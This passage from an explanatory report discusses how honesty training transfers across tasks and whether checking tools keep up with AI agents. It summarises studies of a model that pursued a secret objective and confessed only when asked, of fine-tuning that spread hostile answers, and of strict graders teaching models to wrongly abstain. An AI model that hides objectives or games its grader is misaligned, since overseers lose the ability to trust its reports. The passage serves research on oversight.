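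This is a large transfer from simple facts to a very different setting. But the trained model was no less likely to complete its secret objective, and it confessed only when asked. The reader of an ordinary report may not know what to ask. The model's instructions also stated its objective, whereas an agent that misdiagnoses a slow database may have no sign that it is wrong.

Dishonesty can also spread. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises an experiment in which training GPT-4o to write insecure code led to harmful or hostile answers on about 20% of unrelated tasks, up from none. In another, making 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behaviour by over 20%.

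In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) rewarded models for answering factual questions correctly or saying "I don't know" when unsure. The models learned to abstain on new questions, but they chose when to do so about as well as the original model could by answering each question 32 times and abstaining when its answers disagreed. The grader's knowledge corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

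The grader's mistakes carried over to the model much more when they covered a whole category. One strict AI judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states. After training with that judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. Neither its accuracy nor its overall rate of abstention revealed the problem.

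None of these experiments trained a model on claims like exit codes and counts and then measured whether its diagnoses became more honest. They show that transfer between tasks can be strong, but a developer can't assume it will be useful.

### Whether checking tools keep up

The other reply is that checking is getting easier too. Agents can now supply proofs for claims that until recently needed an expert's judgement, and better displays of an agent's record help models find decisions that users would question. Catalini and colleagues expect such tools, simulated practice for new experts, and agents that become more cautious when oversight is weak to slow the growth of unverified work.

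Developers can also test a check before they train on it. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted which kind of failure a checker would cause by auditing the checker and running a short pilot. Yue and Vance found a cheap alternative to a strict judge by rewarding a model for giving the answer that most of its earlier samples agreed on. On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the answer key, and they kept about nine in ten of the former capitals.

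Progress is less certain for claims that need judgement. A majority vote of five AI judges caused nearly the same loss of former capitals as a single judge, because the judges shared a doubt. Ding and colleagues cite work on a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth drops sharply once a program can no longer check the reward.

An improved check can also lose its value once developers train on it, as *d* did in the example at the start. A developer who uses audit results as a reward should therefore keep a separate set of audits out of training, and that set should include diagnoses and other claims that are slow to check.
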